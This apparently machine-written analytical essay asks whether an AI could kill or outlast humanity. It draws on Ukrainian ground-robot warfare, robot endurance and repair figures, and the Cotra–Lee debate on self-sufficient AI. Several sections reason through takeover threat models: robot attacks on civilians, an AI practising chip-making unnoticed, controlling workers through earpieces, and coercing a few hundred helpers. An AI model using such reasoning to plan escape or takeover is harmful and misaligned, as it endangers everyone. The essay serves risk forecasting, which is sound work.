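People decide when Ukraine's ground robots fire, partly as a matter of policy. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting the robots choose whom to kill, because children and elderly people still live in the areas where the army fights. An attacker that wanted to kill civilians could let its robots shoot at anyone they detected, which is technically easier than telling soldiers from civilians.

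An AI could therefore do much of what is listed in the top half of the table, at least with a working radio link. Its robot could then watch a road and shoot for up to two days before needing hands-on help from a person.

Zinkevych told The Telegraph that the robot did the work of three to six soldiers. If its operators, drone pilots and service crew worked in shifts, they may have outnumbered the infantry they replaced. Ukraine still benefits greatly, because they work kilometres from the shooting and can do the same job again the next week.

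### Attacks without infantry

Ukrainian robots have attacked as well as defended. Bidochko dates the first fully robotic operation with ground robots to late 2024 and credits it to Khartiia, a National Guard brigade. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* describes a Wall Street Journal report on a Khartiia assault involving 50 flying drones and an unspecified number of ground robots. Russian FPV drones dived at the robots and nearly destroyed one, which fired back. The brigade took the position and then sent people in to secure it. The Journal's reporters watched footage of the fight, but Ukraine supplied it.

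The attacks of 2026 were more varied. In May, Ukraine's 100th Mechanised Brigade attacked with three robots, one of which distracted the defenders while another carried 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). In July, an unmanned boat put a robot with a machine gun ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it fired on targets. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive* reports that in September, heavy drones carried attack robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. The last two operations got robots past water and defended ground they could not have crossed alone, but each needed another vehicle and people to prepare it.

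In the largest attack, which came to light on 6 November, the Third Army Corps sent 28 robots without infantry against Russian positions near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. Eighteen carried anti-tank grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight were packed with explosives. Russian sources say FPV drones and bombs dropped from the air stopped them.

The Russian and Ukrainian accounts of this battle agree unusually well. The Israeli military commentator Yigal Levin learned of it from Russian reports, which included video. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, published in a Ukrainian newspaper, Axe (2026) accepts that the Russian drones won. Armies have little reason to invent their own defeats, so this is better evidence than the 45 days, and it supports the opposite conclusion.

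Axe thinks the defeat will not matter much, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attack of the same size could succeed. That is reasonable for a country with factories to replace the robots it loses, but an attacker that had only those 28 would have had none left.

The robots did more for the corps by supporting soldiers. In September and October, during an offensive called Vivaldi, the corps reportedly retook more than 176 square kilometres near Lyman. Zinkevych says that robots handled up to 80 percent of the supply work and 90 percent of the evacuations of wounded soldiers. 24 Канал reports that they in effect replaced about 6,000 infantrymen in the most dangerous places. These figures again come from only one side.

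### What stops the robots

Bidochko writes that mines, FPV drones, gunfire, broken communications and difficult terrain frequently destroy ground robots. Robots can survive some of these. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot called Bizon drove about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a casualty, along a route that commanders considered too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. An FPV drone hit it and it briefly lost contact with its operator, but it brought the soldier back alive. The round trip took 12 hours, an average of about two kilometres an hour, which is less than half normal walking pace.

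Soft ground alone can strand a robot. A photograph taken on 12 November 2026 shows Ukrainian soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sand beside the road between Kramatorsk and Druzhkivka. Deep mud can also trap wheels and tracks. Closer to the front, soldiers could not safely walk up to a stuck robot and push it. Makar calls it "unacceptable" to risk a life for a piece of metal, and the brigade uses other robots to retrieve damaged ones when it can.

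The robots' batteries also run out. A spokesperson for the Third Army Corps told Washington Technology that there is "never enough" charge or ammunition. The corps fits larger batteries or gives each robot two to four batteries. Extra batteries reduce the time a robot spends charging, but someone has to carry and connect them.

The radio link is a more complicated weakness. A jammer does not have to damage the robot. It transmits noise on the frequencies the robot uses, and the robot stops understanding its operator when the noise is too strong compared with the signal. In open space, radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power, then at the robot

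noise ÷ signal = (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

If the operator is 10 kilometres from the robot and the jammer is 2 kilometres from it, the noise is (10/2)² = 25 times as strong as the signal. If a drone relays the operator's signal from 1 kilometre away, at the same power, the ratio falls to (1/2)² = 0.25, so the signal is four times as strong as the noise. Real radios can resist some jamming, for instance by switching frequencies, and hills and trees block signals unevenly. But an attacking robot still tends to become easier to jam as it drives away from its operator and towards the enemy, because the operator's signal gets weaker and the jammer's noise gets stronger.

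Experts disagree about whether radio problems affect ground robots more than flying drones. The researcher David Kirichenko writes in the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) that ground robots are harder to jam. 24 Канал describes their radio conditions as much worse because of the terrain and vegetation. Both could be right, since a hill that cuts a robot off from its operator may also shield it from the jammer. A ground robot that loses contact can also wait for the link to return, whereas a flying drone soon has to land.

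24 Канал recommends controlling the robots through fibre-optic cable or with AI. Cable can't be jammed, but it is hard to protect from cuts over several kilometres. AI would need no link at all if it ran on the robot. The Droid TW 12.7 can already plan its own route to some extent, according to Nasha Niva, but its users still rely on operators. When researchers tested unaided robots on trails and off-road courses, the robots usually needed help within a few kilometres, even though the routes had no mines.

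### How many robots a long fight uses up

Opponents adapt, which can shorten a robot's life even as robots improve. A Khartiia commander says that ground robots near Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four, and blames FPV drones and mines (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*). People who expect robots to overcome their limits within a few years are usually thinking of fixed obstacles like stairs and rivers rather than opponents who adapt.

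The effect on numbers is large. If robots last an average of L missions, then

robots used up = missions ÷ L

and the risk of losing a robot on any one mission is about 1/L. The table applies the midpoints of the commander's two ranges to 100,000 missions, and to a month as busy as November.

| Missions per robot | Risk of loss per mission | Robots used up in 100,000 missions | Robots used up in a month like November |
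|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 7% | about 7,400 | about 2,400 |
| 3.5 | 29% | about 28,600 | about 9,100 |

This is only an illustration, because it applies one commander's estimate for one dangerous sector to the whole front. It might also understate the losses. If each robot's last mission fails and nobody logs it, a robot that lasts 3.5 missions adds only 2.5 missions to the count, and 100,000 logged missions would use up 40,000 robots.

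Ukraine's purchases suggest that ground robots last longer on most of the front than at Kupiansk. The Ministry of Defence had contracted for more than 22,000 of them by 20 August, nearly twice as many as in the whole of 2025. If each robot lasted 3.5 missions, the year's missions up to that date would have used up more robots than the ministry had ordered, delivered or not. If each lasted 13.5 missions, they would have used up about a third of the number ordered.

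The same contracts amount to about 2,900 robots a month. At that rate, each robot would have to last about 11 missions for Ukraine to keep up November's pace without shrinking its fleet. Units also buy robots with points and donations, so the number of missions needed per robot may be somewhat lower.

Some robots last much longer. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that, according to a Ukrainian soldier, one Termit robot made 18 supply trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move. About one robot in four would survive 18 missions at the older Kupiansk loss rate, and only about one in 400 at the newer rate. The Termit either worked somewhere safer or was extremely lucky. Soldiers are also more likely to tell reporters about a robot like that than about one that hit a mine on its first trip.

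Ukraine accepts these losses because the alternative is to lose people. One soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. Washington Technology puts the price of a ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000, so the six would have cost between $60,000 and $180,000. Few armies would hesitate to spend that to save a soldier, but the rescue depended on having a seventh robot to send.

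Russia has a similar problem. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that these losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. If so, Russia can fall back on people when its robots run out, which an AI acting alone could not do. The figure of over 4,000 is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally was only 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022. One count may include robots that were hit and later repaired, but any wartime total should be treated with caution.

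### Do the robots hold the ground?

If the story is broadly true, the 45 days support the view that robots can already hold ground. While the robot could fire, Russian infantry could not use the crossroads, and that is most of what an army means by holding it. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, thinks units that make full use of ground robots could need up to 30 percent fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 percent fewer.

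Others think people are really holding the territory. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said in its *‘Robots don’t bleed’* that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory and compared them to tanks without infantry support. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has said that today's technology cannot replace people on a large scale. Kirichenko says people are needed because when small groups of Russians slip into a town, soldiers have to go in, clear the buildings and stay there.

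These views could both be right, because a robot can replace the soldier in the trench while making the army more dependent on the people who drive, watch, load and repair. Biletskyi's forecast is about infantry at the front, and it could come true even if every robot still needs people. For an attack on humanity, that dependence matters more than the replacement of infantry. An AI acting alone could copy only the robots, the drones and the operator's role in the Ukrainian arrangement, because it would lack the soldiers and mechanics that a state could provide.

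Assaulting a position is also harder than defending one. The robot at the crossroads had to cover one stretch of ground that the enemy wanted to cross, and the enemy came to it. In an assault, robots have to go to the enemy, and the assaults that succeeded were either small or ended with people walking in to take the position.

### Soldiers and civilians

Most people would be much easier targets than the Russian army, because they have no jammers, mines or FPV drones. A robot that lasts three missions near Kupiansk might last for months in a suburb before a part wore out, so the rate at which Ukraine loses robots should not reassure anyone about a first strike on an undefended town.

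Civilians would be harder targets than soldiers in other ways. Soldiers have to attack or defend particular places, so they keep coming within range. A family could go round a crossroads that a robot was guarding, stay indoors, or leave at night while the robot was away having its gun cleaned. To reach people indoors, robots would have to search buildings, which Kirichenko says still requires infantry.

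The attackers would also need somewhere safe to service their robots. Zinkevych's crew could work four kilometres from the line of contact because Ukrainian soldiers and air defences protected the country behind them. If robots attacked people everywhere, hostile people would surround every charging point unless a friendly army held the area. Residents could cut the power cable or burn the ammunition store without going near an armed robot.

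They would not stay unarmed for long either. Governments would send their armies, and volunteers can learn to fly the small, cheap FPV drones that defeated 28 robots near Lyman. The robots would do best in the first days, before their opponents had organised, and judging by Kupiansk, their losses would then rise.

Servicing alone would take many workers. Suppose an attacker used one armed robot for every thousand people on Earth, or about eight million robots. If each needed four hours of servicing every two days, like the one at the crossroads, a mechanic working eight hours a day could look after four of them, and the attacker would need two million mechanics. With spare batteries and two-hour services, it would need one million. Those mechanics would be human unless the attacker had robots that could clean guns, change batteries and maintain each other.

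## Whether machines could power, repair and replace themselves without people

An attacker whose robots could service each other would not need human mechanics, but something would still have to generate electricity, make spare parts and build replacements for robots beyond repair. People do nearly all of this today, though some robots can recharge themselves. Figure, an American humanoid robot company, says its Figure 03 can step onto a stand and charge wirelessly through coils in its feet.

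### How long one robot can work

A robot's endurance comes from a simple division:

working time = battery energy ÷ average power draw

The Figure 03's battery holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours, enough for five hours "at peak performance", according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*. That implies an average draw of 460 watts. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* gives the four-legged Spot a 564 watt-hour battery and a typical runtime of about 90 minutes, which implies an average of about 376 watts. Spot recharges in 60 minutes, according to its product page, Boston Dynamics' *Spot*. Figure's charger supplies 2 kilowatts, so it should fill the Figure 03's battery in about 70 minutes, or a little longer if charging slows near the end.

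| | Figure 03 (humanoid) | Spot (quadruped) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery energy | 2,300 Wh | 564 Wh |
| Working time per charge | 5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Average power draw | 460 W | 376 W |
| Recharging time | about 70 minutes | about 60 minutes |
| Most it could work in a day | 19.5 hours | 14.4 hours |

These are manufacturers' figures, and a robot lifting heavy boxes might use much more power. But even 14 hours a day is more than most people work, so battery life probably wouldn't stop robots from running a factory with plenty of chargers. It would limit them more away from the factory. At its top speed of 1.6 metres per second, Spot would cover at most 8.6 kilometres in 90 minutes, so it could go about 4 kilometres from its charger and still get back.

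Better software can make a battery last longer. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, trained a small quadruped to walk with as little effort as possible. They measured

cost of transport = mechanical work done at the joints ÷ (robot's weight × distance)

On flat ground in simulation, this fell 56 percent, from 0.64 with a standard training method to 0.28, and the robot could still cross rough ground about as well.

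But walking accounts for only about half of the power Spot uses. Its battery lasts 180 minutes when the robot is switched on with its motors off, so its computers and sensors must draw about 188 watts, the other half. If the same 56 percent saving applied to the power used for walking, Spot would run for about two hours and five minutes. Even if walking used no energy, the battery would last only three hours.

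Batteries also wear out. If a pack lasts for 1,000 full charges, a fairly typical figure for lithium-ion, a Figure 03 working around the clock would need a new one after about eight months, and a Spot after three and a half months.

How long the motors, gears and fingers last is harder to establish. Lee's elbow motor that grinds down after a week was hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how long real parts last. But China's AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, told the state newspaper Global Times that building a working prototype and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

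The burden of repairs depends on how quickly the mechanics work as well as how often robots break:

share of the fleet's time spent on repairs = hours per repair ÷ working hours between breakdowns

Suppose each humanoid breaks down once a week, after about 136 hours of work, and a person could fix it in four hours. Robots that worked as fast as people would spend 3 percent of their time repairing each other. But in the PhAIL benchmark, the best AI-controlled robot picked items about 20 times more slowly than a person working by hand. If robots were also that slow at repairs, each repair would take 80 hours, and the fleet would spend 59 percent of its time on them. These figures leave out the work of making the parts.

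### How many robots there are

Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). For all of 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000, while another research firm, Omdia, counted just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint's figures add up to about 54,000 humanoids over 21 months, some of which have probably broken since.

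Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ, partly because it isn't obvious which robots qualify as humanoid. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100. One maker in Counterpoint's count also sells a two-armed robot on wheels, which a stricter count might leave out.

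Few of these machines do anything like repair work. Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent of the first half's shipments went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 19 percent or so served or guided customers. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, or about 4,000 robots together. TechNode instead reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 percent, perhaps because it counts robots that companies rent out for shows as "commercial."

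Even the robots in factories mostly do standard jobs such as carrying, sorting and inspecting, and a Counterpoint analyst quoted by Infox.ru says industrial use is still largely experimental. The best systems of 2026 did badly at loading a dishwasher, so probably no humanoid could walk into an unfamiliar plant, find a fault and fix it without help.

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the world had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, over 90 for every humanoid in Counterpoint's count. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, but the total rose by only about 410,000, or 9 percent, so roughly 190,000 older machines must have dropped out of the count. These robots are good evidence that machines can work for years when people maintain them. But most do one job in one place and can't go and repair other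 robots.

### From a quartz mine to a data centre

Repairing robots would be only a small part of keeping an AI running. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency, published in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, requires AI systems to be able to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Robots operating without people would first have to keep the power on, which means maintaining the power stations, the power lines and the buildings that house the chips. The robots themselves would use fairly little of the electricity. A million Figure 03s would draw about 460 megawatts while working, around half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

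Expanding would be harder for the AI than keeping itself running. At first it could fit more copies onto the same chips by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would need new chips. To make them, it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into the wafers using lithography machines, which project the patterns with light. It would also need to build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with its own pollution and protect itself from events such as geomagnetic storms.

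It is hard to say where this list ends. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that the chip and energy industries depend on many thousands of components from the rest of the economy. For example, a power station may need a new bearing, which requires steel, grease and somebody to deliver it.

Cotra's definition is stricter than an attacker would need. An AI that wanted to outlast the last human survivors would have to keep running for some years, and it might manage that without making any new chips. The definition also counts only what the AI is in a position to do, so an AI that could run a power station by controlling robots is not self-sufficient if there are no robots there.

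In a later post, Planned Obsolescence describes three thresholds for any industry. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without people. At "parity", losing the machines would slow the industry more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", the industry would produce more if the people left. Farming hasn't reached even adequacy, since tractors and combine harvesters stop when nobody operates them.

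Cotra thinks AI research is already very close to adequacy and could reach supremacy about three years after that. She expects the resulting AI to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating the production of AI would then mainly require putting AI to work in enough places and making enough robots for it to control.

People might not notice when machines first became capable of running an industry on their own. Cotra says nobody would hand AI research over to machines that were only just capable of it, and the owners of a power station would have even less reason to test whether it could run without staff.

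### Why killing everyone too soon would be suicide

The research group AI Impacts uses this dependence to criticise a well-known picture of AI takeover, in which everyone on Earth dies in the same second. If that happened in anything like today's society, the AI would probably stop working too. Graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models, last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step relies on a few key companies in different countries, and much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads.

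An AI might work all of this out for itself, but it couldn't be confident that it had without practice. AI Impacts argues that people would detect such practice much more easily than bad intentions. They might not be able to tell whether an AI is lying about its goals, but they would probably notice if it began making its own semiconductors.

This is a strong point about a secret takeover, but a chipmaker that openly used an AI to run its factory would give the AI the practice it needed.

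One reader objected that AI Impacts had not tried to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems, and so had missed obvious ways around some of them. For example, the AI would inherit every processor on Earth, including new ones still in their boxes, and unused chips age slowly. If it ran a tenth of them at a time, each for six years, the supply could last 60 years. On this view, processor lifetime is the AI's least urgent problem, because power stations and the robots needed to restart them would run out of fuel or break down much sooner.

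AI Impacts also considers an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. It argues that such an AI probably has no long-term goals, and so has less reason to seize power and kill people. This is reasonable but not completely reassuring because, as AI Impacts acknowledges, an AI might want something that doesn't require it to survive, just as some people commit murder-suicide.

### Ten years or fifty

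Cotra and Lee disagree much more about when self-sufficient AI will arrive than about what it is. In their 2026 debate, Cotra thought it would more likely than not arrive within ten years, and in January she had written that it might come within five. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never arriving, with a median estimate of 50 years.

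Part of this gap comes from a disagreement about tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, rather than about robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might develop them by directing people and robots in laboratories. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find some method like this, but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has much evidence about this, so the dispute over ordinary machines is easier to assess.

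Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. She asked whether a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots might eventually be enough. Lee said no, because the remaining jobs would be scattered across the world. Someone would have to climb a telephone pole in one country and crawl under a building in another, and a mine in Chile that supplied something essential would need a person on site.

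Even a little work can require many people if it is scattered across many sites. As a rough example, suppose the AI depends on 100,000 mines, factories, substations and other sites, and each needs one person on hand day and night. If each person works 40 hours a week, covering all 168 hours takes 4.2 people per site, or 420,000 in total, even if each has only a few minutes' work a day. The AI could manage with fewer by flying people between sites and letting some breakdowns wait. Robots that could do the last 1 percent of the work would remove the need for people, so both forecasts depend heavily on how good general-purpose robots are.

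Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. This is because thousands of workers in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, meaning skills they have never written down, such as knowing which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra has two replies. AI companies could train their systems on these jobs, because automating them would be profitable. Or AI systems could become so good at learning that they would read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

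Lee doubts that replacing the workers would be so profitable, since it might save their salaries without making the factory any faster. Cotra answers that the world needs many more chip factories than it can currently build or staff. Lee accepts that new factories would be profitable, but suspects that the difficulty of passing on Taiwanese expertise holds them back. If so, an AI that could learn that expertise would be very valuable, which supports Cotra's argument.

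Trial and error would be slow in a chip factory, though. A wafer takes roughly three months to process, so an AI that changed an early setting might wait weeks to find out whether the change had helped. It could test many settings in parallel, but that would ruin a lot of wafers. Learning from the existing staff would be much quicker, but an AI could do that only while they were alive and willing to cooperate, or at least to be filmed.

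**Repair.** Lee thinks production is much easier to forecast than reliability, and a calculation shows how much both matter. Counterpoint expects companies to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If production doubled every year after that, it would reach about 51 million in 2036, and the number still working would depend on how long each one lasted:

| How long each robot lasts | Humanoids working at the end of 2036 |
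|---|---|
| More than ten years | about 102 million |
| One year | about 51 million |
| One month | about 4 million |
| One week | about 1 million |

Ten doublings in a row would be extraordinary, but forecasters expect shipments to nearly double each year for the next few years. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth of nearly 95 percent a year, to more than 510,000 robots by 2030. Production alone would therefore not rule out Cotra's ten years. Lee's doubts about wear would still matter, because if robots lasted only a week, the AI would have about a hundredth as many.

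There are 5 million industrial robots and only tens of thousands of humanoids, which supports Lee's view that simpler machines will beat humanoids at most jobs. But humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, while the number of industrial robots grew by 9 percent in 2025.

Cotra accepts that specialised machines may do much of the work, but thinks maintaining a mine or a power station involves too many surprises for anyone to build a machine to handle each one. So both think self-sufficiency probably requires something like a capable humanoid, but they disagree about whether one is coming soon.

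### Factories that build factories

If robots could ever do all the physical work of making more robots, their numbers might grow very fast. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, sets out how this might happen. It predicts that this growth would begin after AI has automated most mental work, and would be slower than that automation because building a factory takes longer than copying a program.

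In the first stage, people still do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them. Forethought estimates that individual workers could become about twice as productive and that better-run organisations could triple output. Office workers whose jobs had disappeared might double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12 (2 × 3 × 2), which Forethought rounds to about ten.

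This is probably too high, because the gains overlap. Some well-run firms produce more because their workers are more productive, so multiplying the two gains counts part of the benefit twice. But the stage would matter even if output only doubled, because the cameras would also record much of the workers' tacit knowledge, which would help teach the machines to work without them.

In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including making robots. A single robot probably couldn't copy itself, so a network of factories would do it together, each making parts for machines that make other machines. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast this network could double.

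One way to estimate how quickly factories could replace themselves is to compare what they produce in a year with what they are worth. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years of production to match their worth. Forethought thinks clever AI management could cut that to a year or less.

The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice a typical worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought then lengthens this estimate to allow for the cost of building new factories, shortens it because AI would replace expensive human planners, and ends up at about a year.

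These sums are less certain than they look, because the note's main text gives about a year for the first doublings, while its appendix concludes that they would take "a few years". Forethought says the number of robots in the world last took six years to double, whereas the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

Both methods also assume that robots can do all physical work as well as people. A robot working day and night at the speed of the AI in the PhAIL benchmark would do about $6,000 of work a year. It would take nearly 17 years to pay for itself and would almost certainly wear out before then.

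Wear affects the factory estimate too. Roughly,

net growth per year = (value produced ÷ value of equipment) − share of equipment that wears out

On the American figures, annual production is 48 percent of the equipment's value. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, the stock grows by 38 percent a year and doubles in a little over two years. If the average machine lasts less than about two years, more than 48 percent wears out each year and the stock shrinks. Lee's complaint that robots wear out too fast is therefore also an objection to the industrial explosion, at least until robots last for years or can repair each other cheaply.

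The calculation also leaves out mines, railways and power grids. These generally need more equipment than factories do for each dollar of output, so the whole system would take longer to double. Forethought recognises that one slow-growing kind of equipment could limit the growth of everything else.

If growth did start, Forethought expects it to speed up as robots became cheaper to make. It estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. In a third stage, microscopic machines might double their numbers in days or weeks. The evidence for this is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but unlike robots, they don't need chip factories to do it.

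### What dependence on people would prevent

For now, an AI that wants to survive has a strong reason not to kill everyone, because it would need tens of millions of workers. That reason would weaken as the number of workers needed fell, and nobody knows exactly what that number is now. An AI could also misjudge its own abilities. It might kill everyone believing that it could run a power grid without them, and only then find out that it couldn't.

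An AI's dependence on human workers protects people less if its takeover leaves them at work. Lee thinks an AI could in principle run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with it, and tens of millions of workers could in theory bring such an AI down by going on strike. But the power stations that supply its data centres also supply hospitals and homes, so a strike that shut them down would also cut off the strikers' families.

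Cotra points out that the number of people an AI would need matters a great deal. An AI that needed a million people would have to control something like a country. If it needed only a few hundred, it might be able to threaten them or find enough willing helpers.

Human attackers would not need self-sufficient machines, because people would still run the power stations and workshops. But such machines could make a state far more dangerous. Forethought warns that a country that pulled ahead fast enough in AI and robotics could gain a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world.

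Dependence on people also would not deter an AI that was indifferent to its own survival, although its attack would falter once the people who maintained its robots had died or fled. That could save survivors in remote places, but it would not help people in the first cities attacked.

### What Cotra and Lee would watch

The two debaters mostly agree on what would change their minds in the next two or three years. Both would follow the number of humanoid robots and what they can do. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair, and Cotra to whether robot hands are improving and what limits them.

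Production of humanoid robots is rising quickly, but how they are used is a more demanding test of self-sufficiency. Counterpoint expects logistics, manufacturing and car-making to take 72 percent of the humanoids installed in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics took 18 percent. If most new humanoids were still dancing or collecting data at the end of 2027, the large shipment figures would be little evidence of self-sufficiency.

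Robots that help to make robots would be more direct evidence. Counterpoint reports that Tesla and Figure both plan production lines where robots do this. The strength of the evidence would depend on how much of the work the robots did and how often a person had to step in, since a robot that only moves boxes between human workers would hardly bring self-sufficiency closer.

Lee and Cotra disagree about what slow growth in humanoids would mean. Lee calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine". If robotics advanced rapidly but companies made few humanoids, that would suggest to Lee that people still had an essential role. Cotra would also count specialised machines as evidence that people were becoming less essential, as long as those machines were taking over more of the work.

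Cotra most wants somebody to map the whole process of producing and powering AI, from the mines onwards, and record which tasks people do and which machines do. Researchers could start by finding out how automated the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC already is. They could then use the map to estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and check each year whether that number had grown.
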